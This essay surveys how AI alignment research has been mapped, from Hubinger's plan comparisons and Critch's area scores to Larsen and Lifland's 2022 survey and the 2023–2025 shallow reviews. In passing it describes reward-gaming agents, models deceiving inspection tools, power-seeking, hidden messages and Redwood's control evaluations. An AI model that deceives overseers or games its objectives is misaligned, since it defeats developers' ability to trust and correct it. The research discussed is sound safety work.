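# The shallow reviews of AI safety by Gavin Leech and Stag Lynn, compared with earlier surveys of alignment research

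## How alignment research was surveyed before August 2022

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend. In one small failure, developers rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting markers along the track, and it learned to go in circles hitting the same ones. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment. It covers all research on AI systems themselves that aims to prevent large unintended harm, but not policy work such as regulation. Many people in the field focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and on existential risk, the possibility that such a system could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage.

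These definitions are not fully settled. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a 2026 conference paper, identifies three concepts of alignment in the machine learning literature and argues that work that advances one can set back another.

Researchers usually divide alignment work into agendas, which are lines of research united by a shared aim, method or group of people. An agenda often spans several organisations. In 2022, for example, Anthropic, Conjecture and Redwood Research were all working on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally, and each was doing other work as well. A list of organisations therefore differs considerably from a list of agendas, even when both cover the same people.

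Either list is hard to make. Much of the field publishes on LessWrong, a discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion for alignment research. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, links this habit to the era of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, when online communities and research centres came to host much of the discussion. Forum posts and formal papers can describe the same work differently. A 2021 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda came with a forum post explaining that the paper was about mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that search for ways to reach goals of their own, but the string "mesa" appears nowhere in the paper. Some of the discussion also takes place in private documents and never becomes public.

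Two pairs of writers have tried to list the whole field. Thomas Larsen wrote most of *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), and Eli Lifland wrote the rest and added his own opinions. Gavin Leech launched a yearly index of active agendas with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), and has compiled these "shallow reviews" with Stag Lynn. When Leech entered the field, about five years before the first review, people warned him that it was pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it had no agreed problems or methods. He came to agree, because the active agendas had changed completely since then.

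Several people had surveyed alignment research before any of the four did, mostly with a narrower job in mind.

### Surveys of plans

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) collected complete plans and judged them all by the same four criteria. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the existing literature mostly took one approach at a time and dealt with half the problem.

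Under that plan, developers first train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment where honesty, cooperation and accepting correction earn it more reward, hoping to copy the pressures that made humans cooperative. People then inspect the trained model for deception or catastrophic behaviour, using transparency tools and hostile test cases.

Outer alignment is the question of whether people would like a model that really did optimise for its training objective. Here the answer depends on which behaviour succeeds in the training environment, which Hubinger thought very hard to foresee. An agent might follow instructions only because doing so gets it resources. Agents might also learn to cooperate with each other but not with us, much as humans might treat aliens.

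Inner alignment concerns whether a trained model pursues the training objective, since it can score well while pursuing something else. The plan relies on the final inspection, after which developers can discard a bad model and start over. Hubinger thought inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a crude proxy for the goal, but was unlikely to catch one that was actively trying to fool the tools. Catching that kind of model would probably require checks during training.

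Hubinger insisted on assessing competitiveness as well as safety, because doing nothing is perfectly safe but helps nobody. The paper introduced a distinction between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the procedure without losing that lead. Reinforcement learning in rich, hard-to-simulate environments looked more expensive than plain language modelling, though that doesn't matter if language modelling alone can't produce anything powerful. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want AGI for. The reinforcement learning plan needs an environment that teaches all those jobs, and Hubinger doubted that anyone could easily build one.

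The criteria become useful once there is a second plan to compare. In imitative amplification, a human answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, this amounts to an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. Outer alignment then depends on what those humans do, and performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into easier pieces, two questions that don't arise for the first plan.

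Hubinger left out approaches that do not build advanced AI through machine learning, as well as global agreements not to build it. He also warned that the plans' inventors might not endorse his versions of them. The paper explains what a plan has to achieve but includes very little about how many people were pursuing it.

Two years later Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied a much narrower test to current proposals in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), asking whether they addressed what he calls the sharp left turn. In his view, an AI system's capabilities will at some point start to generalise very widely, but its alignment will not generalise nearly as well, and many of its earlier safety properties are likely to break. In the post before it, *A central AI alignment problem*, he had argued that working out how to aim an AGI at all is harder than deciding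 where to aim it. He said he was pessimistic largely because almost nobody was working on the obstacles he saw as central.

This is a clear test, but it depends on the premise that alignment will not keep pace with capabilities. A reader who rejects that premise can agree that a plan ignores the sharp left turn and think no less of the plan.

### Surveys of areas, motives and components

Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, rated whole areas of research. He had just spent two years on a long report with David Krueger. According to CHAI's announcement (2020), the report explains how twenty-nine research directions bear on existential risk. Critch (2020) wrote *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* for students and established AI researchers thinking of changing fields. He gave ten existing areas scores out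 of ten for how much contributions would help prevent an existential catastrophe, how much a researcher worried about one would learn there, and how neglected the area was. He considered an area neglected if it had made too little technical progress relative to the need, however much excitement there was about it. The table gives most of his scores.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
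|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar data | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agency) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
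| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The rows run from areas involving a single AI system to areas involving many people and systems, and the helpfulness scores mostly rise on the way down. This follows from Critch's main claim that getting one system to obey one person is not enough for existential safety, because a society full of obedient systems can still go badly wrong. He thought computer scientists could help most by showing in advance that society's future demands on AI companies are technically feasible, so that companies cannot easily dismiss them as impossible.

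The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the low score for robustness. Critch had assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so better robustness research would make the release earlier but the released system no more reliable. Christiano proposed instead that companies release a system once its reliability and speed together pass a threshold, in which case progress on reliability does make the released system more reliable. Critch replied that in practice reliability dominates the decision so heavily that he could treat it as the only factor, but neither he nor Christiano offered data.

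Christiano also suspected that most of the post's unusual verdicts came from unusual estimates of how large the risks are. This seems right, and it makes the table less useful to readers with different estimates, who would have to fill in the scores again. Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had deferred to essentially nobody in setting them.

Neel Nanda had spent a year trying to get into alignment and found the field confusing. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (Nanda, 2021) took him about 70 hours and drew on feedback from more than 30 people. It sorts the work by why people do it. Some researchers start from a specific story about how AGI causes a catastrophe and try to prevent it. Some draw up plans for building safe AGI, such as training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge. Some prefer work that looks useful in many possible futures.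 Others think the field's basic concepts are still so muddled that clarifying them should come first. A final group tries to bring more researchers into the field.

Sorting by motive explains why a paper on decision theory and an experiment on summarising text can belong to the same field. It works less well for interpretability, which Nanda filed under work that looks useful in many futures, because, as he noted, researchers there often agree on what to do next but have wildly different reasons for doing it. The scheme caught on to some extent. *AI risk intro 2*, an introductory post, reuses his categories nearly word for word and adds AI governance. Nanda never finished the full-length version, *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*. According to a note now on the draft, he published part of it, abandoned the rest, and considers it "extremely out of date".

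*Paradigms of AI alignment*, a 2022 overview by Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, divides the field by what each piece of work contributes to an aligned system. It separates components of alignment from enablers, which make the components easier to get right. The components are Hubinger's outer and inner alignment. Krakovna defined outer alignment as a match between the goal the designer wants and the goal the designer specifies, for example in a reward function. Inner alignment is a match between that specified goal and the one the system's behaviour shows it to be pursuing.

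One of Krakovna's examples shows the second match failing. Developers trained an agent in a video game, CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged every obstacle but ran past the coin to the end. Her enablers are interpretability, the study of bad incentives that AI systems tend to have by default, and foundational theory.

By this point Hubinger had treated interpretability as a component of plans, Critch had rated it among his top two areas, Nanda had considered it a good bet under uncertainty, and Krakovna had classed it as an enabler. *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) had started from another division, into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI. These schemes are all reasonable, and a newcomer could learn a lot from any of them about how to think about interpretability, but would not learn who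 was working on it.

### Who was doing what

A commenter on *My overview of the AI alignment landscape* asked how researchers and money were divided between the approaches. Nanda could offer only a rough impression that industry labs were putting a lot of money and staff time into aligning language models, that MIRI and CHAI had the other large groups of researchers, and that most of the remaining areas were fairly small. He said his guess about CHAI's typical project was speculative. Larsen and Lifland published their survey the following summer and said they wrote it because there was no good source on who was doing what, and why.

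The closest thing to such a source was the "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", a review for donors published every year from 2016 to 2021. It was written by Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in institutional investment, who compared the job to a securities analyst's. Larks read what each organisation had produced in the past twelve months, compared it with the budget, and decided where a donation would do most good. A typical entry introduces the organisation, gives a short and often blunt verdict on each notable paper, and ends with the organisation's finances. To see how urgently a group needed money, Larks divided its cash and pledged funds by the next year's budget. AI Safety Support, which coaches people starting out in the field, had about $440,000 and a planned budget of $650,000, enough for roughly 0.7 years. The 2021 edition gave Larks's own donation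 decision in a simple cipher so that readers could make up their minds first.

*Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response to the previous edition, admired the amount of reading involved and considered drawing conclusions for donors even harder work. Nothing else came close for someone who wanted to know what the main groups had published. But the aim of advising donors shaped the coverage. Larks concentrated on papers because they are easier to measure, preferred judging organisations to judging individuals, and gave only a sample of CHAI's output because there was so much of it. Larks also conceded that a growing share of the best work was happening inside companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where a donor could do little. Papers on an agenda spread over four organisations would appear in four different places, connected only by an informal subject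 tag.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours kept a list of organisations working in the area, which Larsen and Lifland cite among the earlier overviews. It has the same limitation, since a list of organisations does not by itself show which ones work on the same thing.

Both sources would also have needed constant updating. Larks' last edition covered research up to the end of November 2021, and by then Larks was advertising for an assistant because collecting scattered information was taking time away from analysis. Larsen and Lifland's summary table, made less than a year later, has 24 entries, at least six of which are groups that started or announced themselves in 2022.

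## Larsen and Lifland's 2022 survey: organisations, with an opinion on each

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland posted *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* on 29 August 2022, after about 75 hours of work. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it, mostly during SERI MATS, a programme where newcomers to alignment do research under an established mentor. Lifland, a forecaster who used to work at one of the organisations they cover, wrote the rest and helped with editing and structure. They expected to get some things wrong and cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one.

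They also set out to give at least one author's opinion on every approach. There is a good case for this, because many people who look for such a list are trying to decide what to work on. Descriptions alone don't help them much, since almost any plan sounds reasonable in its inventor's words. A reasoned opinion shows where the plan might fail.

The entry on CHAI, for example, discusses the strategy of its leader, Stuart Russell, which builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and an AI both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The AI defers to the human because it is uncertain about the reward. Larsen objected that the game starts from the assumption that the AI is trying to maximise the human's reward, when getting a deep learning system to do that is the hard part. A newcomer could read several papers on the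 game without noticing this assumption.

Larsen also often said what would change his mind. He doubted that Anthropic's interpretability work would scale to AGI because he expected larger networks to be harder to interpret. He said his view would shift if he saw an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew, which people can check for.

Larsen and Lifland may not have known enough to judge all the work they reviewed. They spent 75 hours on 24 table entries, or about three hours each, including the writing. Larsen said he didn't understand Sam Bowman's research at New York University well enough to comment, and admitted he hadn't read the Future of Humanity Institute's work on causality in depth before questioning its focus. Both described their opinions as independent impressions, roughly what each thought before deferring to anyone else, and said their all-things-considered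 views were much less certain. A weakly supported opinion still seems more useful than none if readers can see how weak the support is, as they usually can here.

### The table, the entries and the charts

Each row of the summary table gives the problem an approach focuses on, what it currently does about that problem, and its scale. For OpenAI, the problem is scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems on work too hard for people to check unaided. The approach is to train models on human feedback and then have them automate alignment research, and the scale is 100 capabilities researchers and 30 alignment researchers. Larsen and Lifland put question marks where they were guessing, as with inner alignment for Redwood Research.

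Most rows are organisations or academic labs, but one is John Wentworth's research programme, which has about two people on it, and another is a one-person summer project on overseeing a model's written reasoning. Wentworth was Larsen's SERI MATS mentor. The table also splits some shared work across rows, so using language models to help with alignment research appears four times, for Anthropic, Conjecture, OpenAI and Ought.

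Below the table, each full entry explains the idea, then the motivation, then the opinion. For example, the entry on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's group, describes how ARC imagined an AI that predicts the state of the world and acts on its predictions. ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to reveal what the first one believes. But training on human-labelled answers can reward the system for modelling what a human would think is true. Under motivation, Larsen explained that a working reporter could expose deceptive thoughts early enough for developers to train them away or stop training.

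He wasn't sure that a solution existed even in theory, and he worried that training against the reporter would push the AI towards the cases where the reporter fails. He still considered it one of the most promising approaches, since success would let developers avoid deception. Larsen and Lifland often split the entries for larger groups by project. The entry for Conjecture, a company working on aligning language models, covers four projects and gives an opinion on each.

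A chart in an appendix places the groups by how hard their leaders think alignment is, measured roughly by their probability of doom, and by whether they would rather automate alignment research or solve the problem directly. Larsen and Lifland tried to use something like the median view of each group's leaders. They left out groups they knew nothing about but otherwise preferred to guess, and asked readers to correct them.

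A table then sorts twelve of the groups by how conceptual or applied their work is. MIRI, Wentworth and ARC are mostly conceptual. CHAI, DeepMind and Team Shard (a small group studying how training gives rise to values) do a mix of both. Conjecture, Encultured, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and Ought are mostly applied.

### Where the opinions come from

Larsen assigned a probability of about 95% to deep learning scaling to AGI and about 70% to existential risk from AGI. His median forecast put AGI around ten years away. He thought the core difficulties were inner alignment, especially deception, and how systems behave outside their training conditions. Most of his verdicts follow from these beliefs.

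Larsen criticised work that didn't fit deep learning, such as CHAI's game. He had the same objection to Aligned AI, Stuart Armstrong's company, which wanted to generate every way of extending a learned goal to new situations and then choose a safe one. Larsen couldn't see how to get the chosen goal into a deep learning system. He also criticised work that didn't address deception. He thought Anthropic's training of language models to be helpful, honest and harmless missed the core problems, and that OpenAI's plan dealt almost entirely with outer alignment.

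Larsen's timelines mattered just as much, because he expected the number of safety researchers to keep growing exponentially. Most safety work would then happen shortly before AGI, and every extra year would be very valuable. This is why he wanted Anthropic to publish less, even though he agreed that its interpretability research helped safety somewhat. It is also why he doubted that MIRI's work on the foundations of agency, which he admired, would connect with real systems in time. According to the AGI Show, a podcast that interviewed him, Larsen later worked at MIRI and then co-founded the Center for AI Policy to push for regulation in the United States, which fits these views fairly well.

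Conjecture and OpenAI both hoped to automate alignment research, but Larsen liked only Conjecture's version. In a footnote he explained that Conjecture planned to use models trained purely to predict text, without reinforcement learning that might give them goals. He expected OpenAI's method to produce agents, with the power-seeking problems they bring.

Lifland shared much of this outlook, but with less confidence. He put the chance that deep learning scales to AGI at over 80% and the chance of doom at about 45%. His median estimate for AGI was 25 to 30 years away, with a 10 to 15% chance within ten years. He thought his longer timelines were probably why he was more positive than Larsen about Conjecture's research into how to do alignment research well, since they leave more time for indirect work to produce results.

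Larsen and Lifland disagreed more clearly about Beth Barnes's project at ARC, where she was building tests of whether language models could successfully seek power. Larsen thought there was a 70% chance that capabilities would jump too quickly for such tests to help, while Lifland was very excited to get evidence on how much current models understood about their own situation.

Larsen and Lifland state their numbers, so a reader who disagrees with those numbers can adjust the verdicts accordingly. The verdicts are far from independent, and someone who thinks deception is unlikely would have to revise a large share of them.

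The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent futures containing enormous suffering. Larsen set it aside partly because he put the main version of that risk below 1%, compared with 70% for existential risk. A commenter replied that an outcome 70 times less likely could still deserve priority if it were several orders of magnitude worse. This is a fair objection, and comparing the two probabilities doesn't answer it.

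### Lifland's estimate for Ought

The survey's most explicit judgement is about Ought, a ten-person organisation that built an AI research assistant called Elicit and had once employed Lifland. He was fairly optimistic about using tools like Elicit to speed up alignment research, but much less optimistic about Ought's second aim, moving AI development towards process-based systems. His estimate covers only the second aim.

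Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts outcome-based systems with process-based ones. Developers of an outcome-based system adjust its parts in whatever way improves the final score. Developers of a process-based system break the task into steps that people understand and judge each step on its own merits. A process-based system asked whether iron supplements are a good idea might clarify the question, search for studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones and summarise the rest. Ought hoped that an AI built this way would have no final score to game, and called this "safety by construction".

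Lifland pointed out that several things all had to go right for this to prevent a catastrophe. He gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it had already come true:

- **Process-based systems can compete with end-to-end training for AGI (10%).** End-to-end training adjusts the whole system at once to improve the result. Ought itself conceded that it had usually won, since vision and language research both began with more structured systems and then abandoned them. Lifland also doubted that the tree of humans behind imitative amplification would work.
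- **They are also substantially more aligned (3%).** Lifland set a high bar here. A slight improvement wouldn't do, because it probably had to be large enough to make the difference between catastrophe and survival.
- **Ought builds AGI, or strongly influences whoever does (1%).**

Multiplying these gives 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%, which is about one chance in 33,000.

Lifland then converted the result into money using *.01% Fund* (2022), a funding proposal by the forum writer Linch. It suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. If AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, a 0.003% chance of averting it removes 0.0015 percentage points of risk, worth $15 million to $150 million. Lifland's own figures were slightly higher, at $17 million to $167 million. That is a lot for ten people, and Lifland conceded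 that the odds might be fine given the stakes, though he didn't think the approach was among the most promising.

The table applies the same conversion to other inputs.

| Assumption | Chance of success | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's numbers | 0.003% | $15–150 million |
| Process-based systems certainly compete | 0.03% | $150 million–1.5 billion |
| They are certainly much more aligned | 0.1% | $500 million–5 billion |
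| Ought certainly has the influence | 0.3% | $1.5–15 billion |
| All three factors three times higher | 0.081% | about $400 million–4 billion |
| All three factors three times lower | 0.0001% | about $0.6–6 million |

Lifland called these numbers off the cuff, and each of the three could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all were wrong by that much in the same direction, the answer would change by a factor of 27. The price is no more reliable. Three weeks after the survey came out, Linch added a warning to *.01% Fund* that the figures were "very not robust" and expressed concern about other work relying on them. The proposal had also said that the fund would mostly support areas other than AI safety, where this way of counting might be less useful.

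The third factor lowers the total the most and is also the easiest to dispute. One commenter pointed out that every alignment group has to influence whoever builds AGI, and even researchers inside DeepMind must persuade the rest of the company. A comparison between groups should therefore count only how much less likely Ought was than the others to have that influence.

Process-based methods could also spread without Ought. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, a later forum post, reports that Holden Karnofsky cited Ought when he discussed the idea but said he had got it mainly from Christiano. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model that scores maths solutions was much more reliable when its training included feedback on the process. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold outside maths. This result modestly supports Lifland's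 first factor, though giving feedback on each step falls far short of building a whole system out of steps that people understand.

Ought had less chance to exert influence after it spun off Elicit as a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff to it (Ought, 2023). Lifland's 1% looks like a reasonable guess about Ought, but it would be too low for the idea.

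### Corrections and the last update

Larsen and Lifland warned that the people they described had not endorsed the descriptions, and that the length of an entry reflected how much they knew about a group, not the quality of its work. They knew little about academic alignment research and included only a few academics. David Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, called the missing academic groups a glaring oversight and named several. The finished survey has entries for his lab and for three others on his list. Another participant in the discussion had spent two hours on academic papers and websites, and found it easy to summarise the work but hard to tell what motivated it, which is a real obstacle for a survey meant to explain why people do what they do.

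Cunningham's Law, that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one, worked fairly well for the survey. Larsen had asked for more information about DeepMind, and Rohin Shah, who worked there, supplied a list of projects. The revised entry says that no single agenda describes the team. Thomas Woodside, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, prompted a light rewrite of its entry. Adam Gleave pointed out that Larsen and Lifland had omitted the Fund for Alignment Research, where he was a board member, and they copied his description into the survey.

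Jesse Clifton got Larsen and Lifland to broaden their account of the Center on Long-Term Risk and to separate it from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which shares some of its staff. They didn't update the summary table, which still describes the centre's work as foundational game theory research.

*Alignment Org Cheat Sheet* (2022), a much shorter version by Akash Wasil, soon followed. It describes each of the most promising or popular groups in one sentence and refers readers to the longer survey for analysis. Wasil spent about six hours on it, with Larsen's help. An Anthropic employee complained that the sentence on Anthropic left out most of its work.

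Larsen and Lifland said they might revise their survey but didn't promise to, and they invited others to write future versions. Their last recorded update is dated 10/9/2022, presumably 9 October in the American style. Almost two years after publication, a reader asked for a new one.

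## The shallow reviews of 2023 to 2025: an index of agendas

By the time that reader asked for a new survey, Gavin Leech and Stag Lynn had already published one of a different kind. They began their 2023 review by saying that nobody can improve how a field allocates its people and money without knowing how it allocates them now. They thought the existing overviews of alignment research were mostly too old to help. Researchers also kept almost no shared record of which ideas they had abandoned or renamed, or of how projects were related.

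Leech and Lynn compiled an index that a reader might use to find out what became of an idea they had heard at a conference, or roughly how many people worked on something. They admitted that it was too long to read and expected people to search it with Ctrl-F. They told most readers to stick to the editorial and whichever section covered their own work. Unlike Larks, who reviewed the field for donors, they weren't mainly trying to direct donations.

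The reviewers call their reviews shallow because they aren't specialists in most of what they cover and spend little time on each entry, about an hour in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Larsen and Lifland averaged about three hours, but they were also trying to judge the work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) states that it doesn't comment on quality and warns that activity is not the same as progress.

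The argument for an index seems right to me, but an index isn't enough to decide what to fund. In 2023 Leech and Lynn estimated that about 80 people were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and about two were testing whether different minds learn similar abstractions. A funder who knows this still has to judge which of the two deserves more funding.

### Who wrote and paid for each edition

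In his funding pitch for the second edition, Leech credited the first to "Gavin and Stag" without saying who did what. Much of the 2023 text, including the rules on what to leave out, is in Leech's first person, so he probably decided at least the scope. The second edition (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) appeared on LessWrong on 29 December 2024. Technicalities is Leech's username and Stag is Lynn, and their colleagues were Stephen McAleese, jordinne and David Mathers.

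Arb Research, a consultancy that Leech founded, published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* on 17 December 2025. Its team split about 70 agendas among themselves. It is less clear how much Lynn contributed to this edition.

Leech did the 2023 edition without funding and failed to get any afterwards. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, a pitch on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Leech (2024) offered donors three versions of an update. For $8,000 they would get 80 hours of work, reusing the old taxonomy and leaving corrections to commenters. For $13,000 they would get more checking and editorial, and for $17,000 a section on academic work and a glossy report for policymakers.

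Neel Nanda, who had abandoned his own overview of the field, backed the cheapest version. He thought such collections help newcomers mainly by listing the areas worth considering and the key links, and he expected commenters to find most of the errors. Another donor gave $10,000. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, gave a further $5,000, according to its *Arb Research shallow review of AI safety research*. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and also funded the 2025 edition, to which a donor contributed part of another $10,000.

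Open Philanthropy helped pay for an index that lists many of its own grantees. This matters less because the entries don't rate the work. In 2023, Leech disclosed his own connections, including past work with Team Shard and a burrito from CHAI.

### The 2023 edition

Leech had wanted to cover only alignment, but people pointed out that this would exclude most of the work. Testing what models can do, for example, counts as safety research without being alignment research. He widened the scope to technical AGI safety and sorted the agendas into four groups:

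- **Understand existing models.** This covers tests of what models can do, interpretability, and research on how models learn.
- **Control the thing.** Researchers here try to make a model's behaviour predictable, for example by training it on human feedback or by catching deception.
- **Make AI solve it.** The aim is to have AI systems help with alignment research or with supervising other AI systems.
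- **Theory.** This includes work on what an agent is, and on how to build a powerful one that still accepts correction.

A fifth section covered labs that pursue many projects at once, such as DeepMind's alignment team. Leech said such labs were awkward to fit into a taxonomy of topics. Larsen and Lifland had the opposite problem when several organisations shared an agenda.

The entry on control evaluations at Redwood Research shows what the index records. It first describes the method. Researchers test a plan for deploying an AI system safely by secretly replacing the system with one they have deliberately misaligned, then playing out the scenario to see whether the plan catches it before a catastrophe. The entry then explains the theory of change, meaning how the research should reduce risk. Here, better testing of deployment plans should prevent the most serious failures. The entry also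 lists three researchers, an estimated staff of about ten full-time equivalents (FTE, a count that adds part-time work together), links to outputs and critiques, the funder, and the available resources.

The resources field is the weakest part of the entry, which is unfortunate given the argument about allocation. The $5.3 million listed is Redwood's entire budget, and it appears again under Redwood's work on AI systems that tamper with measurements. Similarly, the entry on indirect ways to detect deception lists the Center for AI Safety's entire $10.6 million. Anyone who added up the column would count some money twice and assign a lot of it to the wrong agenda. Other entries have no figures. The one on concept-based interpretability, for example, has question marks for staff, funders and resources.

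Each full entry also has a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky: trustworthy command, closure (keeping findings inside a project), operational security, commitment to the common good, and alignment mindset. Leech put question marks in place of scores to remind readers how little they often know about each other. The authors dropped the line the next year because they had made their point and it was clutter.

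Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had worked on it recently. He left out secret work, and he left out governance and advocacy because he thought they already got enough attention. He didn't search for academics who don't describe their research as alignment. The list therefore depends heavily on whom Leech knows. He said he didn't go to parties, and he guessed that the list was a couple of months behind.

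### Searches and tags in 2024

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* tried to include work from outside its authors' own circle. They searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, and the main machine learning conferences. They also collected every Alignment Forum post and reviewed the top 100 by popularity and novelty. After these searches, they still included whatever seemed relevant to them, a criterion they called "vibes".

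They started from the 2023 list, moved agendas with no public output that year into a separate section, and put the inactive ones in a "graveyard". The graveyard lists Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's Superalignment team, but superalignment itself, the plan to build an automated alignment researcher and align it, stayed among the live agendas. If they had listed organisations instead of agendas, the idea could easily have disappeared with the team.

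Using agendas also has drawbacks. The authors admitted that they were missing exploratory research, since nobody has written a manifesto for it. They also noticed that much of the most interesting work had ended up under "miscellaneous", and suspected that either their taxonomy or the whole idea of a branching tree was wrong.

The largest change was a set of tags. One tag lists the orthodox alignment problems that an agenda might help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a list of 13 that David Dalrymple (davidad) published in August 2023. They include the difficulty of specifying human values, the risk that an AI system's goals change in unfamiliar situations, and the ability of a superintelligence to fool its supervisors.

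The other tags adapt a three-by-three grid from the researcher Richard Ngo. The target case describes how hard alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter:

| Target case | What the world is like |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | A model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and dangerous abilities are harder to produce than alignment |
| Pessimistic | Somewhere between the other two |
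| Worst case | Power-seeking is widespread, and models can deceive people without practice and hide messages in their outputs |

The broad approach describes the kind of work. Engineering means repeatedly adjusting a system's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, and cognitive work studies the algorithms inside the system. The authors added a fourth approach, maths and philosophy, which supplies concepts for the other three.

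These tags can partly replace a reviewer's opinions without committing the reader to anyone's forecast. A reader who doesn't share Larsen's worry about deception can look for agendas tagged optimistic, such as ordinary training on human feedback. Larsen could have looked for those tagged worst-case, such as Redwood's control work.

The tags are still best guesses by non-specialists, and davidad's list suits some agendas badly. The authors wrote that training on human feedback is an implicit challenge to the list's framing, and for tests of dangerous capabilities they put "none; a barometer for risk". The website for the next edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), describes the list as belonging to one particular view of the field. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying values and only six to the difficulty of building an AI system that accepts correction.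 The second problem could be neglected, but the first is also much broader.

The 2024 edition replaced the resources field with publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, which is easier to verify but often far from complete. The 2023 entry on reward learning, the study of how AI systems can learn what people want, listed $12.2 million, the whole of CHAI's resources in 2021. The 2024 entry lists "more than $1,500", although it names four funders. Actual resources did not fall by that much. The authors had hoped to show funders how much money each agenda already had, but conceded that this was hard.

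### The larger 2025 edition

For the third edition, Arb Research searched much more systematically. The team collected arXiv papers that mention AI alignment, AI safety or steerability in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all Alignment Forum posts. They added a year of Twitter posts, several newsletters and some conference pages. A broader search for "alignment" returned papers on aligning genetic sequences, which they had to remove.

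This produced more than 3,000 candidate links. Language models filtered them for relevance and assigned them to agendas but systematically missed things, so the team reviewed and reclassified the filtered links by hand. The team also asked a model to rebuild the taxonomy from the papers and wasn't impressed by the result. Ten friends in AI safety read a draft of about 80 pages. Then the team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

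Arb Research also replaced the taxonomy's top-level division between understanding and control with one between black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour from outside, and white-box work, which looks inside. The old categories overlapped, because researchers often study a model's internals in order to control it. In 2023 activation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to steer its output, needed an entry under each.

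The new division doesn't fully solve this. Activation engineering is now under white-box work, but the black-box section has its own entry on steering, whose description also mentions changing internal representations. People and papers can appear in several places, which is sensible for readers looking something up. For example, a paper on training models not to scheme appears under OpenAI, scheming tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make models misbehave).

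Arb Research gave tests of models their own top-level section because there were so many, and added sections on training data and on systems with many agents. It also organised the agendas less around charismatic people and more around types of solution. Control began in 2023 as a Redwood entry with three names. By 2025 the entry named Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This kind of spread is hard to see in a survey organised by group.

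At the same time, the authors gave organisations more room by adding an opening section on the safety teams, frameworks and critics of five large AI companies. They estimate that each company has less than 5% of its staff on safety. OpenAI's entry gives its public alignment agenda as "None", which would have been hard to record in an index made up only of agendas.

The scope remained technical and excluded policy and misuse, although an entry still covers tests of whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Arb Research conceded that the review mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. The edition also has a searchable website, and Leech's editorial grew to about 6,000 words and became a separate essay. The edition names funders but no longer gives funding figures.

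### One agenda through three editions

Readers can learn from comparing how the editions cover an agenda such as developmental interpretability. Researchers in this area use ideas from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They hope to catch deception or dangerous abilities as these develop, since it may be too late to intervene once training is over. The main group is Timaeus, a research organisation.

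| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Timaeus | Timaeus | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability |
| Estimated FTE | 10 | "10+?" | 10–50 |
| Target case | No tag | Pessimistic | Worst case |
| Money | $145,000 | $700,050 | No figure |
| Outputs listed | 2 | 4 | 14 |

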